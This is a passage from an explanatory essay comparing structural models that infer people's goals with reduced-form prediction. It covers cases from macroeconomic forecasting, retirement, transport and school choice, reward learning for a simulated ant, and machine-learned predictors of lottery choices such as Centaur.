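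Schorfheide (2008), in a second *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, gives an example of a preference parameter that moves with policy. A standard equation relates hours of work to the after-tax wage, consumption and a parameter for people's willingness to work. Schorfheide calculated the value of this parameter that makes the equation hold in each quarter from 1949 to 2003. A rise of one percentage point in the tax rate on labour was associated with a rise of about 1 per cent in the parameter. It is more likely that the parameter is picking up something the equation omits than that higher taxes made Americans keener to work.

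Unstable parameters do not always lead to bad predictions. Schorfheide fitted a DSGE model to three periods. The estimates implied that firms chose new prices about every 4.5 quarters in 1955–69, every 2.3 quarters in the 1970s and every 4.8 quarters in 1987–2004. Yet the trade-off between inflation and output after a change in interest rates was similar in all three periods, within the margin of error.

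### A good fit with the wrong preferences

*Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010) uses an artificial economy to compare estimated preferences with true ones. The households in this economy differ in wealth and productivity, cannot fully insure themselves against bad luck, and each quarter either work a fixed number of hours or do not work. The researchers added up the households' output, consumption and employment, and fitted a standard structural model with a single representative household to the totals.

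On 50 years of simulated data, the structural model did much better than a vector autoregression, a reduced-form model that predicts each series from the recent values of all of them. The odds in its favour were about ten billion to one. But its estimates of the households' preferences were wrong. It estimated the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage by which people increase their hours when wages rise by 1 per cent, at between 1.6 and 1.9, when every simulated household had an elasticity of 0.4. It also attributed more than a third of the variation in hours to changes in taste, although no household's tastes changed.

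The estimated elasticity mostly reflected how many households were close to the point of taking or leaving a job, which depends on taxes and benefits. This caused trouble when the researchers changed the policy. They increased the share of tax revenue that the government pays out to households from 36 to 50 per cent, and compared the results with the structural model's predictions:

| | Change in the artificial economy | Model's 90 per cent prediction interval |
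|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | −5.3% | −3.2% to −3.0% |
| Output | −2.2% | −3.2% to −3.0% |
| Consumption | +3.1% | +1.8% to +2.0% |
| Welfare, as an equivalent rise in consumption | +5.8% | +3.1% to +3.2% |

All four results fall outside the intervals, which allow for uncertainty about the parameters but not for the chance that the policy might change them. A labour tax cut ranked first among the five policies in the model's predictions, but higher payments to households did the most good. The predictions for a higher tax on capital were more accurate, because that tax hardly affected how many people worked.

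Chang and colleagues cite a similar 2009 experiment with monetary policy, by Timothy Cogley and Takeshi Yagihashi, that had a better result. Some of the model's deep parameters also changed with policy, but its recommendations still worked well in the simulated economy.

A misidentified goal can cause the same failure in the autoregression example. Suppose an analyst concludes that the agent wants its action to equal 0.9 times the current x. This structural model, with a reward function and perfect maximisation, fits the original data exactly, unlike the model with the shrunken forecasts. But when ρ falls to 0.3, it still predicts 0.9x, and its error is 0.40, the same as the regression's. The inferred goal contains the old value of ρ, just as the log π reward contains the value function of the old environment.

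### A simulated ant with two disabled legs

In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, who developed adversarial IRL, published a machine-learning version of this test. They recorded the movements of a simulated four-legged robot, known as the ant, that had learned to run forwards. They then disabled and shrank two of its legs, so that it needed a different gait.

Adversarial imitation trains a decision rule until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. Like the regression, it learns what the agent did in the original conditions, and the resulting rule failed on the disabled ant. Adversarial IRL also produces a reward function. Trained afresh on this reward, the disabled ant found a new way to move forwards, though it did less well than one trained on the true reward.

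The reward transferred only when the researchers restricted it to depend on the state alone. When it could also depend on the action, the disabled ant did not learn to run. A likely reason, based on Kang's proof, is that without the restriction adversarial IRL recovers log π, which here rewards the leg movements of a healthy ant. Even with the restriction, the guarantee holds only if the proof's other conditions are met, such as deterministic transitions, and the demonstrator does not value particular movements for their own sake.

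The disabled ant also got to practise in its new body, which gave it the information that the structural analyst got from knowing the new ρ. The imitated rule had to work without further training. Researchers can easily provide such practice in a simulator, but a real robot might damage itself before it learned to walk. The disabled ant can also fall into postures that the healthy one never adopted. The demonstrations contain no evidence about the reward in those states, so the reward the network assigns to them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

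## Forecasting contests in economics

The researchers who built the artificial economy and trained the ant could look up the true goal. With real people, economists can only compare predictions with what people later did. They have run such contests since about 1950, mostly in periods when nobody had deliberately changed the conditions. Structural models often lost or tied in those periods, but did better when a firm or a government had changed people's options.

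### Large models against naive forecasts

In 1951 Carl Christ tested a model of the American economy that Lawrence Klein had built, with separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and other totals. Christ revised the model, fitted it to data up to 1947 and used it to predict 1948. He compared its predictions with those of two naive rules. One predicts that each total will stay at the previous year's value, and the other that it will change by as much as it did the previous year. Overall, the model did no better than the rules. In a comment on the paper, Milton Friedman wrote that a close fit to the data used for estimation mainly tests the analyst's skill and patience.

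Christ still thought such a model could be more useful than the naive rules. A government can put a new policy into a model, whereas a naive rule gives the same forecast whatever the government does. The forecasts for 1948 did not test that advantage.

Charles Nelson repeated the exercise in 1972 with a much larger model, which economists at the Federal Reserve, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania had built together. He compared its forecasts with simple ones he made by predicting each series, such as output or unemployment, from its own past values and past forecast errors. The large model had smaller errors for most series in the period used for fitting, but the simple forecasts were mostly more accurate in the quarters that followed.

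Christ's and Nelson's results provide little evidence about anyone's preferences. The models were structural in Haile's broad sense, because each equation was meant to describe how some group, such as consumers or employers, behaved. But the economists did not derive the equations from a reward function, so the poor forecasts could not be evidence against one.

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared three structural models of exchange rates with a random walk, which predicts that the rate will stay where it is. The structural models used differences between countries in money supply, income and interest rates, and one also used trade balances. Meese and Rogoff refitted the models every month from late 1976 to 1981 and forecast the dollar's value up to a year ahead. The random walk did as well as any of them. When forecasting the dollar against the German mark a year ahead, the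 random walk had a typical error of about 13 per cent, compared with 16 to 19 per cent for the structural models. Poor forecasts of the inputs cannot explain this, because Meese and Rogoff gave the structural models the actual later values of money, income and the other variables.

A random walk can also forecast well when the structural model is right. Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 that if traders care about the distant future almost as much as about next month, and if changes in economic conditions persist, today's exchange rate reflects nearly everything that anyone knows about tomorrow's. Changes in the rate are then almost unpredictable, even for an economist who knows exactly what traders want. This only partly defends the models that Meese and Rogoff tested, because their forecasts used the actual later conditions, which should have given a correct model some advantage.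 But it means that failing to beat a naive forecast is weak evidence against a theory of people's goals.

### Models built on preferences

The DSGE models that central banks now use start from a reward function. Households in these models choose how much to work and spend, and firms set prices to maximise profits. The usual benchmark for their forecasts is a vector autoregression.

In *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models*, Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013) tested Frank Smets and Raf Wouters's 2007 model, the best-known DSGE model. For each quarter from 1992, they fitted the model and its rivals to the previous 20 years of data, using only figures that forecasters had at the time. They then forecast output growth, inflation and interest rates up to two years ahead.

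No model was best throughout. For output growth, a simple autoregression, which uses only the series' past values, was usually most accurate one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model was most accurate two years ahead. For inflation, the reverse was true. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts also got worse over time compared with its rivals'. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest this happened because Smets and Wouters had designed the model to fit data up to about 2004, so even its forecasts for the 1990s benefited from some hindsight, and only the last few years were a fair test.

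The choice of comparison model also matters. Earlier studies had usually compared the DSGE model with an autoregression of the same seven series. With two lags, that autoregression has 105 coefficients, which is a lot to estimate from 80 quarters of data, so researchers use Bayesian methods to pull the estimates towards prior guesses. Gürkaynak and colleagues found that an autoregression with only three series and no prior guesses forecast better than the large Bayesian one. Outperforming the large one was therefore weak evidence that the DSGE model forecast well.

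Other comparisons have given mixed results:

- *Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models* compared four DSGE models with Bayesian autoregressions and found that the economic structure did not reduce accuracy. Given the Federal Reserve staff's estimates for the current quarter, the models also matched the staff's forecasts of output growth and interest rates, but not of inflation.
- Tänzer (2024), in *Multivariate macroeconomic forecasting*, used American data from 1964 to 2020. A Bayesian autoregression forecast better than a DSGE model, and a neural network improved the forecasts further, with gains of up to 50 per cent for inflation.
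- Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel (2026), in *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions*, compared 11 DSGE models and two Bayesian autoregressions in the United States and the euro area. Simple models did well in stable periods and at short horizons. DSGE models with more detail on credit, jobs or the central bank's inflation target did better in recessions, and the autoregressions were best at forecasting interest rates.

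The 2026 result loosely fits Lucas's argument, since old patterns are most likely to break in recessions. But a recession changes many things at once, and Čapek and colleagues also found that the ranking depended on the series, the horizon and the measure of accuracy.

A tie can also mean that all the forecasts were poor. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers*, Edge and Gürkaynak found that a DSGE model predicted inflation and growth very poorly, and that statistical models and professional forecasters did just as badly. The economy was calm for most of the period they studied, and its small movements were mostly unpredictable. In such a period, a model with the right preferences has little chance to forecast better than the others.

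McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, tested more directly whether a good fit supports the preferences in the Smets–Wouters model. They shuffled the labels on the data, so that the model might be given hours worked as inflation and investment as hours worked. After such a shuffle, the parameters for how households value work and spending have no sensible meaning. Yet the fit was often only slightly worse, and in a large percentage of cases it improved, even on data not used for fitting.

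McDonald and Shalizi also generated data from the model and tried to recover the parameters they had put in. The estimates were still poor with centuries of simulated data. So even if American households had exactly the preferences in the model, economists' records would be far too short to measure them this way. McDonald and Shalizi tested only one model, but many central banks started from it when building their own.

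### An offer to retire early

In 1982, a large American firm unexpectedly offered its older office workers a bonus of three to twelve months' salary if they retired that year. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992), in *Three Models of Retirement*, used the offer to test three kinds of model. They fitted each model to the retirement decisions of 993 men aged 50 or over in 1980, when there was no such bonus. They then predicted how many of the 800 who still worked at the firm in 1982 would leave.

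The simplest model was a probit, a standard regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The best version that did not include age used a man's expected salary, the value of his pension and Social Security benefits, and how much those benefits would grow if he worked one more year to predict whether he would retire.

The other two models assume that a man compares retiring now with retiring at any later age up to 70. In the option value model, he finds the single later retirement date that looks best today and keeps working if it beats retiring now. In the dynamic programming model, he also values the chance to change his mind. Suppose two plans for next year will each turn out to be worth 0 or 2, with equal and independent chances. Each is worth 1 on average, so the future is worth 1 in the option value model. But a man who can wait and pick the better plan gets 2 three times out of four, which makes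 the future worth 1.5. The dynamic programming model uses this larger number, but it requires much harder calculations, which Lumsdaine and colleagues doubted real people could do.

They measured misfit with a chi-square statistic, which compares the predicted and actual departures at each age. Lower is better.

| Model | Misfit in 1980 | Misfit under the 1982 offer | Weight on rewards five years ahead | Predicted fall in retirement at 62 without early Social Security |
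|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 28.2 | 67.5 | – | 22% |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 | 57% | 17% |
| Dynamic programming, Gumbel shocks | 38.2 | 33.5 | 9% | 34% |
| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 | 64% | 15% |

The probit fitted best in 1980 and did worst in 1982, when it predicted far too many retirements. Lumsdaine and colleagues attributed this to its one-year horizon. Another probit, which used age and a rough measure of the gain from waiting, had a better log score in 1980 than the option value model (−277.8 against −280.3). But it predicted almost no response to the bonus, because it relied on age, which the bonus did not affect.

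The forward-looking models correctly predicted a large response. The share of men working at 50 who would have left by the end of their sixtieth year was 37 per cent at 1981 departure rates and 77 per cent at 1982 rates. The option value model predicted 86 per cent and the Gumbel version of dynamic programming predicted 92. Dynamic programming had the lower misfit, but option value was closer on this cumulative measure. Lumsdaine and colleagues concluded that dynamic programming, the more complex rule, described behaviour no better than the simpler one.

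This is good evidence that the men looked several years ahead, but much weaker evidence about how they valued the future, as the last two columns of the table show. The two versions of dynamic programming differ only in the assumed shape of the random shocks. Both predicted a large response to the bonus, yet in one version a man gives rewards five years away 9 per cent of the weight of rewards today, and in the other 64 per cent, leaving aside the chance that he dies first. If Social Security stopped paying benefits before 65, one version predicts a 34 per cent fall in retirements at 62 and the other a 15 per cent fall. The response to the 1982 offer could not show which prediction is right, because the offer changed a different part of the men's options.

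The models also all underpredict retirement at 65. In 1980, 85 per cent of the firm's 65-year-olds left, but the option value model predicted 35 per cent. Lumsdaine and colleagues found the same gap in every version of that model they had estimated, and thought it was unrelated to earnings or benefits. Perhaps men retired at 65 because it was customary. A model whose reward function contains only money and leisure cannot represent that motive, though it can still predict the response to a bonus.

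### A new railway and a school subsidy

Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area in 1972, Daniel McFadden and colleagues surveyed how local people travelled to work. They fitted a softmax model in which commuters weigh the cost and time of each way of travelling, and used it to predict that 6.3 per cent of commuters would take the train. The official forecast was 15 per cent, and the actual share was 6.2 per cent.

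A reduced-form model of train use was impossible because there were no trains to observe. The structural model could make a forecast because it described a train as a combination of attributes that people already weighed against each other, such as travel time and cost. Pathak and Shi (2017), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work*, quote McFadden's later admission that there was some luck involved, since the forecast's standard errors were much larger than its actual error.

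The total also hid a large mistake. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, has written that the researchers first treated walking to a station as a separate option, and that the model overpredicted its use by a factor of twelve. The main reason was that walking to a BART station differed from walking to a bus stop because of the neighbourhoods where the stations stood. The model's estimate of how much commuters disliked each minute of walking came from trips to bus stops. This description of their preferences was wrong, or at least incomplete, even though the forecast for the railway as a whole was almost exact.

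Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin faced a similar lack of precedent in 2006. Mexico's government had begun to pay poor families whose children attended school. To measure the effect, it had randomly selected 320 of 506 villages to receive the payments first. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size without using data on families who had received the money. They compared its predictions with the experiment's results.

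Todd and Wolpin could predict the subsidy's effects because children's wages varied. A child at school gives up a wage, so a 100-peso subsidy lowers the cost of attendance by as much as a 100-peso fall in that wage. If parents respond to both in the same way, the analyst can learn the effect of a subsidy from families who never received one. The predicted effects on attendance came fairly close to the experimental ones. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better scheme. It predicted that moving money from the early grades, which most children completed anyway, to the later ones would increase schooling at about the same cost.

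The success supports the assumption that parents respond to a peso from the grant as they would to a peso of wages, but later work casts doubt on it. In 2012, Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago fitted another structural model, using data that included the villages that received the grant, and found that the grant had a larger effect than an equal change in wages. Neither study needed to establish why parents value schooling. They might care about the child's future earnings or about having the child looked after during the day, and either motive could produce the same response to a subsidy.

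### School choice in Boston

Researchers who already know the result of a reform can adjust their model until it fits. Parag Pathak and Peng Shi ruled this out by publishing their forecasts for a school choice reform in Boston in advance. Until 2013, Boston let families rank any primary school in their third of the city, plus a few others. From 2014, each family got a list based on its home address. For a typical child entering K1, the younger of the two kindergarten grades, the reform removed 16 schools from the options, added three and kept nine.

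Pathak and Shi fitted softmax models to the old rankings. In these models, a family's reward from a school depends on its distance from home, its test scores, the racial mix of its pupils, whether a sibling attends it and similar features. They compared the models with a heuristic that has no fitted parameters. The heuristic ranks schools for every family from the highest official quality tier to the lowest, and from nearest to farthest within a tier, with separate rules for siblings, children already enrolled and children still learning English.

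Pathak and Shi (2018), in a later version of their paper, compare the forecasts with what happened in each of 14 neighbourhoods. "Access" in the table is a child's chance of getting a place at a school in the top two tiers if the family ranks those schools first. K2 is the older grade. All the figures are errors, so lower is better.

| | Heuristic | Softmax | Heuristic, actual applicants | Softmax, actual applicants |
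|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1: access (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| K1: distance to school (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| K1: children without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| K2: access (percentage points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| K2: distance to school (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| K2: children without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

The softmax model won clearly in K1, but in K2 the heuristic was slightly ahead on two of the three measures. The main problem was the forecast of who would apply. Pathak and Shi had expected 1,482 children already in the system to apply for K2, but 2,051 did. They had also expected 31 per cent of K2 applicants to qualify for English-learner programmes, but the city changed its language test and only 15 per cent qualified.

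Given the actual applicants instead of forecast ones, the softmax model was more accurate than the heuristic on every measure. The heuristic's error for K2 access rose from 13 points to 22, because its mistakes about what families wanted had been offsetting errors in the applicant forecast. It predicted that more than half of families would rank a top-tier school first, but fewer than 35 per cent did.

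The heuristic, like the structural model, describes what families want, so this contest does not compare a structural model with one that has no goals. Pathak and Shi explain that a purely reduced-form model would have been hard to build because the lists of available schools had hardly changed since 1988, which left little past variation to learn from, and because 80 schools can form about 10²⁴ different lists.

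Pathak and Shi refitted the softmax model to the choices families made after the reform, and its predictions of the three outcomes hardly improved. They conclude that the original model had captured stable parts of families' preferences. This holds for the model's overall predictions, but some of its individual estimates changed a lot. In the 2013 data, families in richer areas appeared to put less weight on a school's maths scores than families in poorer areas did, but in the 2014 data they appeared to put more. The estimated preference for schools within a mile of home fell by two-thirds.

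Pathak and Shi acknowledge that many of the estimates differ significantly between the two years, and they warn against reading the estimates too literally. A family that seems to want a school with many white and Asian pupils may want something that such schools tend to have, such as a good reputation or a safe neighbourhood. The forecast works as long as these features continue to go together. It would fail if the city made an unpopular school safer and demand rose, because the model attributes the school's unpopularity to other things and would predict no change.

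The model was still useful to the city. Pathak and Shi checked how often each forecast put two of the plans Boston had considered in the wrong order, using a softmax model refitted to the new choices and applicants as the standard. The original softmax model got the order wrong in 16 per cent of comparisons, and in 5 per cent when it had the right applicants. The heuristic got it wrong in 32 per cent. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the plans Boston rejected, so the test relies on a softmax model as its standard, which may favour the softmax forecasts.

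### The dispute over method

Tests like these are rare, and Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made this a central complaint in 2010. They argued that better research design had made empirical economics more credible. Economists increasingly looked for experiments, or for accidents of policy that work like experiments, and compared people affected by a change with similar people who were not. This comparison estimates the effect of the change without a full model of anyone's goals.

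Angrist and Pischke criticised economists who study competition for relying on simulations, for instance to predict how a merger will affect prices. They wanted evidence that such simulations are accurate, and wrote that supporters of this approach "seem to favor it as a matter of principle". The evidence Pathak and Shi list is mixed. In 2006 Craig Peters found that simulations of airline mergers did not accurately predict later ticket prices. But Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair used a structural model of salespeople to design a new pay scheme, and reported in 2011 that after a company adopted the scheme, the results matched the model's predictions.

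One weakness of comparisons with past events is that someone has to judge which events are alike, and in what respects. Liran Einav and Jonathan Levin agreed in 2010 that economists should study more past mergers, but doubted that the effects of one merger are a good guide to those of another.

Michael Keane, also writing in 2010, argued that research designs depend on theory more than their users admit. One of his examples was Angrist's well-known study of men who had faced the Vietnam War draft. A lottery based on birthdays decided who was liable to serve, so Angrist could estimate the effect of military service by comparing the later earnings of men with different lottery numbers. The estimate is valid only if the numbers affected earnings through service alone. But an employer might have been less willing to train a man who was likely to be drafted, and the man might have stayed in college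 to avoid the draft. So although the lottery made the groups comparable at the start, an analyst needs some account of what the men and their employers were trying to do to interpret the later difference in earnings.

Keane also thought that structural economists had done too little to test their models. Rust made a similar concession in "The Limits of Inference with Theory", his 2014 review of Wolpin's book *The Limits of Inference without Theory*. Rust agreed with Wolpin that data alone cannot answer many important questions. But structural models have to leave out a great deal to keep the calculations manageable, and people's choices can be consistent with many different preferences and beliefs.

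More recently, Rawat and Rust have compared structural models to crash tests, because the models let governments try out policies on a computer before trying them on people. Car makers can rely on crash tests partly because they know what happens in real crashes. Economists seldom have comparable evidence, so studies like those of Boston and Mexico, which check a simulation against a real change, are valuable. In both cases the two approaches worked together. In Mexico, the experiment measured the effects of the payments, and the structural model suggested a better way to spend the money, although nobody had tested that suggestion.

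Keane's argument is stronger on the question of goals. An experiment that raises only the price of a good can show how much less of it people buy, but any reward function that implies the same response would explain the result. Angrist and Pischke could reply that most policy questions do not require knowing the reward function.

### Estimating only what a question needs

Raj Chetty developed this reply in 2009 under the name "sufficient statistics". The researcher derives a formula for a policy's effect on people's welfare, then estimates only the quantities in that formula. This is a version of Marschak's maxim for questions about welfare.

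A tax on a single good is the classic case. Suppose the government raises the tax slightly and gives the revenue back to the public. On every unit that people still buy, they pay a little more and get the same amount back, so these effects cancel. Some people stop buying a unit that was only just worth its price to them, so they lose almost nothing. But part of that price was tax, which the government no longer collects. The total change in welfare is therefore

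dW/dt = t · dx/dt

where W is welfare in dollars, t is the tax per unit and x is the number of units sold. If the tax on a packet of cigarettes is $1 and a rise of 10 cents reduces sales by two packets, the loss is about $2.

Any set of preferences that leads to the same fall in sales gives the same answer, so the analyst does not need to know why people buy cigarettes or how their tastes differ. A well-designed study of past tax changes can estimate this fall. Chetty therefore presented the method as a bridge between the two camps, since it gets a welfare result, which usually requires a structural model, from the kind of evidence that Angrist and Pischke prefer.

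Chetty acknowledged that this approach needs a new formula for each question, and that the estimate holds only near the conditions in which the analyst measured it. To evaluate a tax of $10, the analyst would need to know how sales respond at every rate from $1 to $10. If no government has ever charged such rates, the analyst would have to predict responses to untried policies, which is the problem structural models are meant to solve.

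The formula also depends on a choice rule. People who stop buying lose almost nothing only if they were right about what the last packet was worth to them. Suppose Bob, the smoker who may or may not want to stop, ignores $3 of harm to his own future health each time he buys a packet. The formula then becomes

dW/dt = (t − 3) · dx/dt

and the same rise in the tax, with the same fall of two packets, produces a gain of $4 instead of a loss of $2. Sales figures can show how many fewer packets people like Bob buy. The $3 has to come from other evidence about which of their purchases are mistakes.

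## Machine-learned predictors of human choice against theories of choice

When a structural model forecasts badly, the model may be wrong or people may be hard to predict. In a laboratory, researchers can tell which by giving hundreds of people the same choice. They can train a flexible machine-learning model on the answers, see how predictable the answers were, and judge theories against that level of predictability.

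### Completeness

A common experiment asks people for a lottery's certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment they would accept in its place. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, used the answers of 179 students in Zurich to the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. They tested cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. If a lottery pays x with probability p and y otherwise, the theory values it at

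w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y)

Here u is the value of money, which can differ between gains and losses, and w is a weighting function that can exaggerate small probabilities. Expected utility theory, the older standard, is the special case in which w(p) = p.

A naive forecast, that people value each lottery at its average payout, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory had an error of 68.43 on data not used to fit it. A lookup table, which predicts the average answer for each lottery, had an error of 65.58. No forecast based only on the prizes and probabilities could do much better than the table, because different students gave different answers to the same lottery. A theory's completeness is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

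completeness = (103.81 − 68.43) / (103.81 − 65.58) ≈ 0.925

Some writers instead quote 95 per cent, from an earlier version by Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. That version's formula left out the step that converts a lottery's value back into money, and the version put expected utility at 11 per cent.

Raw errors can mislead without such a benchmark. People who try to invent random coin flips switch between heads and tails too often. The squared error in predicting the eighth flip starts at 0.25, and a model of this habit reduces it by 0.0008. But the lookup table reduces it by only about 0.006, so the model is 14 per cent complete. Completeness also depends on the questions the model is tested on. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play an unfamiliar game, in which some players think more steps ahead than others. It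 was 97 per cent complete for games where one action is clearly the best reply to an opponent who plays at random, but 68 per cent complete for a broader set of games.

A very flexible theory would be nearly complete whatever people did. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang therefore also fit theories to artificial data, generated at random within some basic constraints. A theory's restrictiveness is its average error on these data as a share of a naive model's error. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reports a restrictiveness of only 0.28 for prospect theory on two-outcome lotteries. The theory thus removes 72 per cent of the naive error even on the artificial data, which makes its 92 per cent on real answers less impressive. Lotteries with more outcomes would be a stricter test, because the theory rules out more of the possible answers to them.

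*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes another correction, called "probabilistic completeness". It averages completeness over all the parameter values a theory allows, weighted by the probability the theory assigns to them, whereas ordinary completeness uses only the values that fit best. If a theory allowed two equally probable settings, one 90 per cent complete and the other 10, its probabilistic completeness would be 50 per cent and its ordinary completeness 90.

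Even a theory that did well on all these measures could be wrong about what people want. Suppose someone values an even chance of $100 at $40. Each extra dollar may matter less to them than the last, with u(x) = x^0.76, while they treat the odds correctly. Or they may value every dollar equally but treat a 50 per cent chance as if it were 40 per cent. If every lottery pays either one prize or nothing, both accounts can fit the same choices, because a value function x^α with probability weights w(p) gives the same certainty equivalents as a linear one with weights w(p)^(1/α). Lotteries with two different prizes can help to separate the accounts, but only if the rest of the theory is right. The difference would matter to a financial adviser, because someone who underweights the chance of winning may be making a mistake.

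### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest previous dataset. They replaced parts of the classic theories with neural networks. In neural expected utility, a network learned how people value money, while the rest of the theory, including a softmax choice rule, stayed the same. In neural prospect theory, networks also learned how people weight probabilities. An unrestricted network could combine all the prizes and probabilities of both gambles in any way.

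| Model | What it could learn | Pairs where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | The value of money | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | The value of money and the weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | Any relation between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | When to use each of two value functions and two weighting functions | 84.15% |

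The unrestricted network gained about 2.5 percentage points over prospect theory, but only with a lot of data. With as few gambles as earlier experiments had used, theories that people had devised tended to predict better than the networks. The learned versions of expected utility and prospect theory needed less data. With a quarter of the data or less, they outperformed every formula for u and w that researchers had proposed.

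The biggest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Expected utility and prospect theory value each gamble independently, so they predict that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C will also usually choose A over C. The unrestricted network does not have to follow this pattern. Its success is evidence against all models that give each gamble a fixed value and apply a softmax. But it doesn't show that people's goals change with the options, because someone might want as much money as possible and still compare gambles by a shortcut, such as looking first at the worst outcomes.

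Peterson and colleagues then put some theory back into the model. Their mixture of theories has two value functions and two weighting functions, and small networks determine how to blend them for each pair of gambles. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead predicts a fixed probability of choosing it. This model was almost as accurate as the unrestricted network and needed less data.

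One of the mixture's value functions gives losses more weight than gains, and one of its weighting functions exaggerates small probabilities, as prospect theory says. In neural prospect theory, which has only one weighting function, the exaggeration was much smaller than psychologists usually find. The distortion of probability inferred from the same choices therefore depended on what else the model could vary, which is a reason to be cautious about treating any one of these functions as a measurement of something in people's minds.

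Some of the network's advantage may also have been specific to this experiment. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that its online participants were closer to indifferent than participants in an earlier laboratory study when one gamble was clearly better than the other. They added noise to the choices of a network trained on the laboratory data, and it then predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not trained on them. An unrestricted network can learn how often people click carelessly, which improves its predictions without showing how people weigh risks.

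### New people and new lotteries

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) tested whether models fitted to one group of people could predict the responses of another. They gathered certainty equivalents for two-outcome lotteries from 44 groups in 14 earlier papers. They fitted expected utility, prospect theory and two flexible algorithms to each group's data. One of the algorithms was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

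In 38 of the 44 cases, both algorithms predicted new answers within a group better than either theory did. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6 per cent larger than the forest's, and expected utility's was 21 per cent larger.

The researchers then used each fitted model to predict a different group. They divided its error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to that group directly, so a score of 1 would mean that the transferred model did as well as the best of these. In 90 per cent of cases, prospect theory scored between 1.02 and 2.62. The forest scored between 1.02 and 6.42, so it sometimes transferred just as well, but its worst scores were much higher.

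The theories' advantage came from predicting how people value new lotteries, rather than from predicting new groups of people. Thirty of the groups, each from a different country, had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and among these groups the theories and the algorithms had nearly identical transfer errors. The advantage therefore doesn't show that prospect theory had found something common to people everywhere while the forest had learned the quirks of each group. It was largest when the forest had trained on one of the three groups whose lotteries all had the same pair of prizes. In those cases, the forest's error was about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times in the rest, as estimated by a simple decision tree.

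Andrews and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on this one valuation predicts $3 for every lottery. An expected utility model uses it to estimate how much people dislike risk, and can then value any other lottery. For a lottery that pays $20 with 10 per cent probability and $10 otherwise, it predicts a little under $11. If the actual valuation is $11, the tree is wrong by $8.

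Extrapolating in this way from one lottery to another requires a rule, but the rule does not have to involve a goal. An analyst might notice that $3 equals the lowest prize, which is zero, plus 60 per cent of the average amount by which the prizes exceed it. For the second lottery, this rule gives $10 plus 60 per cent of $1, or $10.60. The rule contains nothing about what people want, yet it is nearly as accurate as expected utility here. Accurate predictions for new lotteries are therefore evidence that a model has the right structure, which may or may not include the right goal.

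Within groups, a version of prospect theory that gave every extra dollar the same value had an average error 1.08 times the forest's, compared with 1.06 for the full version. Most of the theory's accuracy therefore came from its description of how people treat probabilities. Its description of how people value money, the part of the theory closest to a reward function, could be quite wrong with little effect on the predictions.

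### Centaur, a language model trained on experiments

The models so far each predict one kind of choice. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025) built a single model to predict people's behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments written out as text. The training adjusted a small set of additional weights and left Llama's own unchanged. The transcripts contain the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. Psych-101 covers more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people, in tasks that range from gambling to moral dilemmas, according to *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a statement from Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works.

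On participants it had not seen, Centaur had an average log score of −0.44 per choice. Cognitive models designed for the particular experiments averaged −0.56, and Llama without the extra training −0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent for the choice the person made. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from those in its training data, Psych-101. The first replaced the spaceships in a Psych-101 treasure-hunting experiment with magic carpets. The second was a game with three options, when similar games in the training data had only two. The third was a set of logic questions unlike anything in Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did in all three tests. These results show that Centaur can predict choices beyond the exact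 tasks it trained on, but not whether it does so in anything like the way people make them.

### Possible shortcuts

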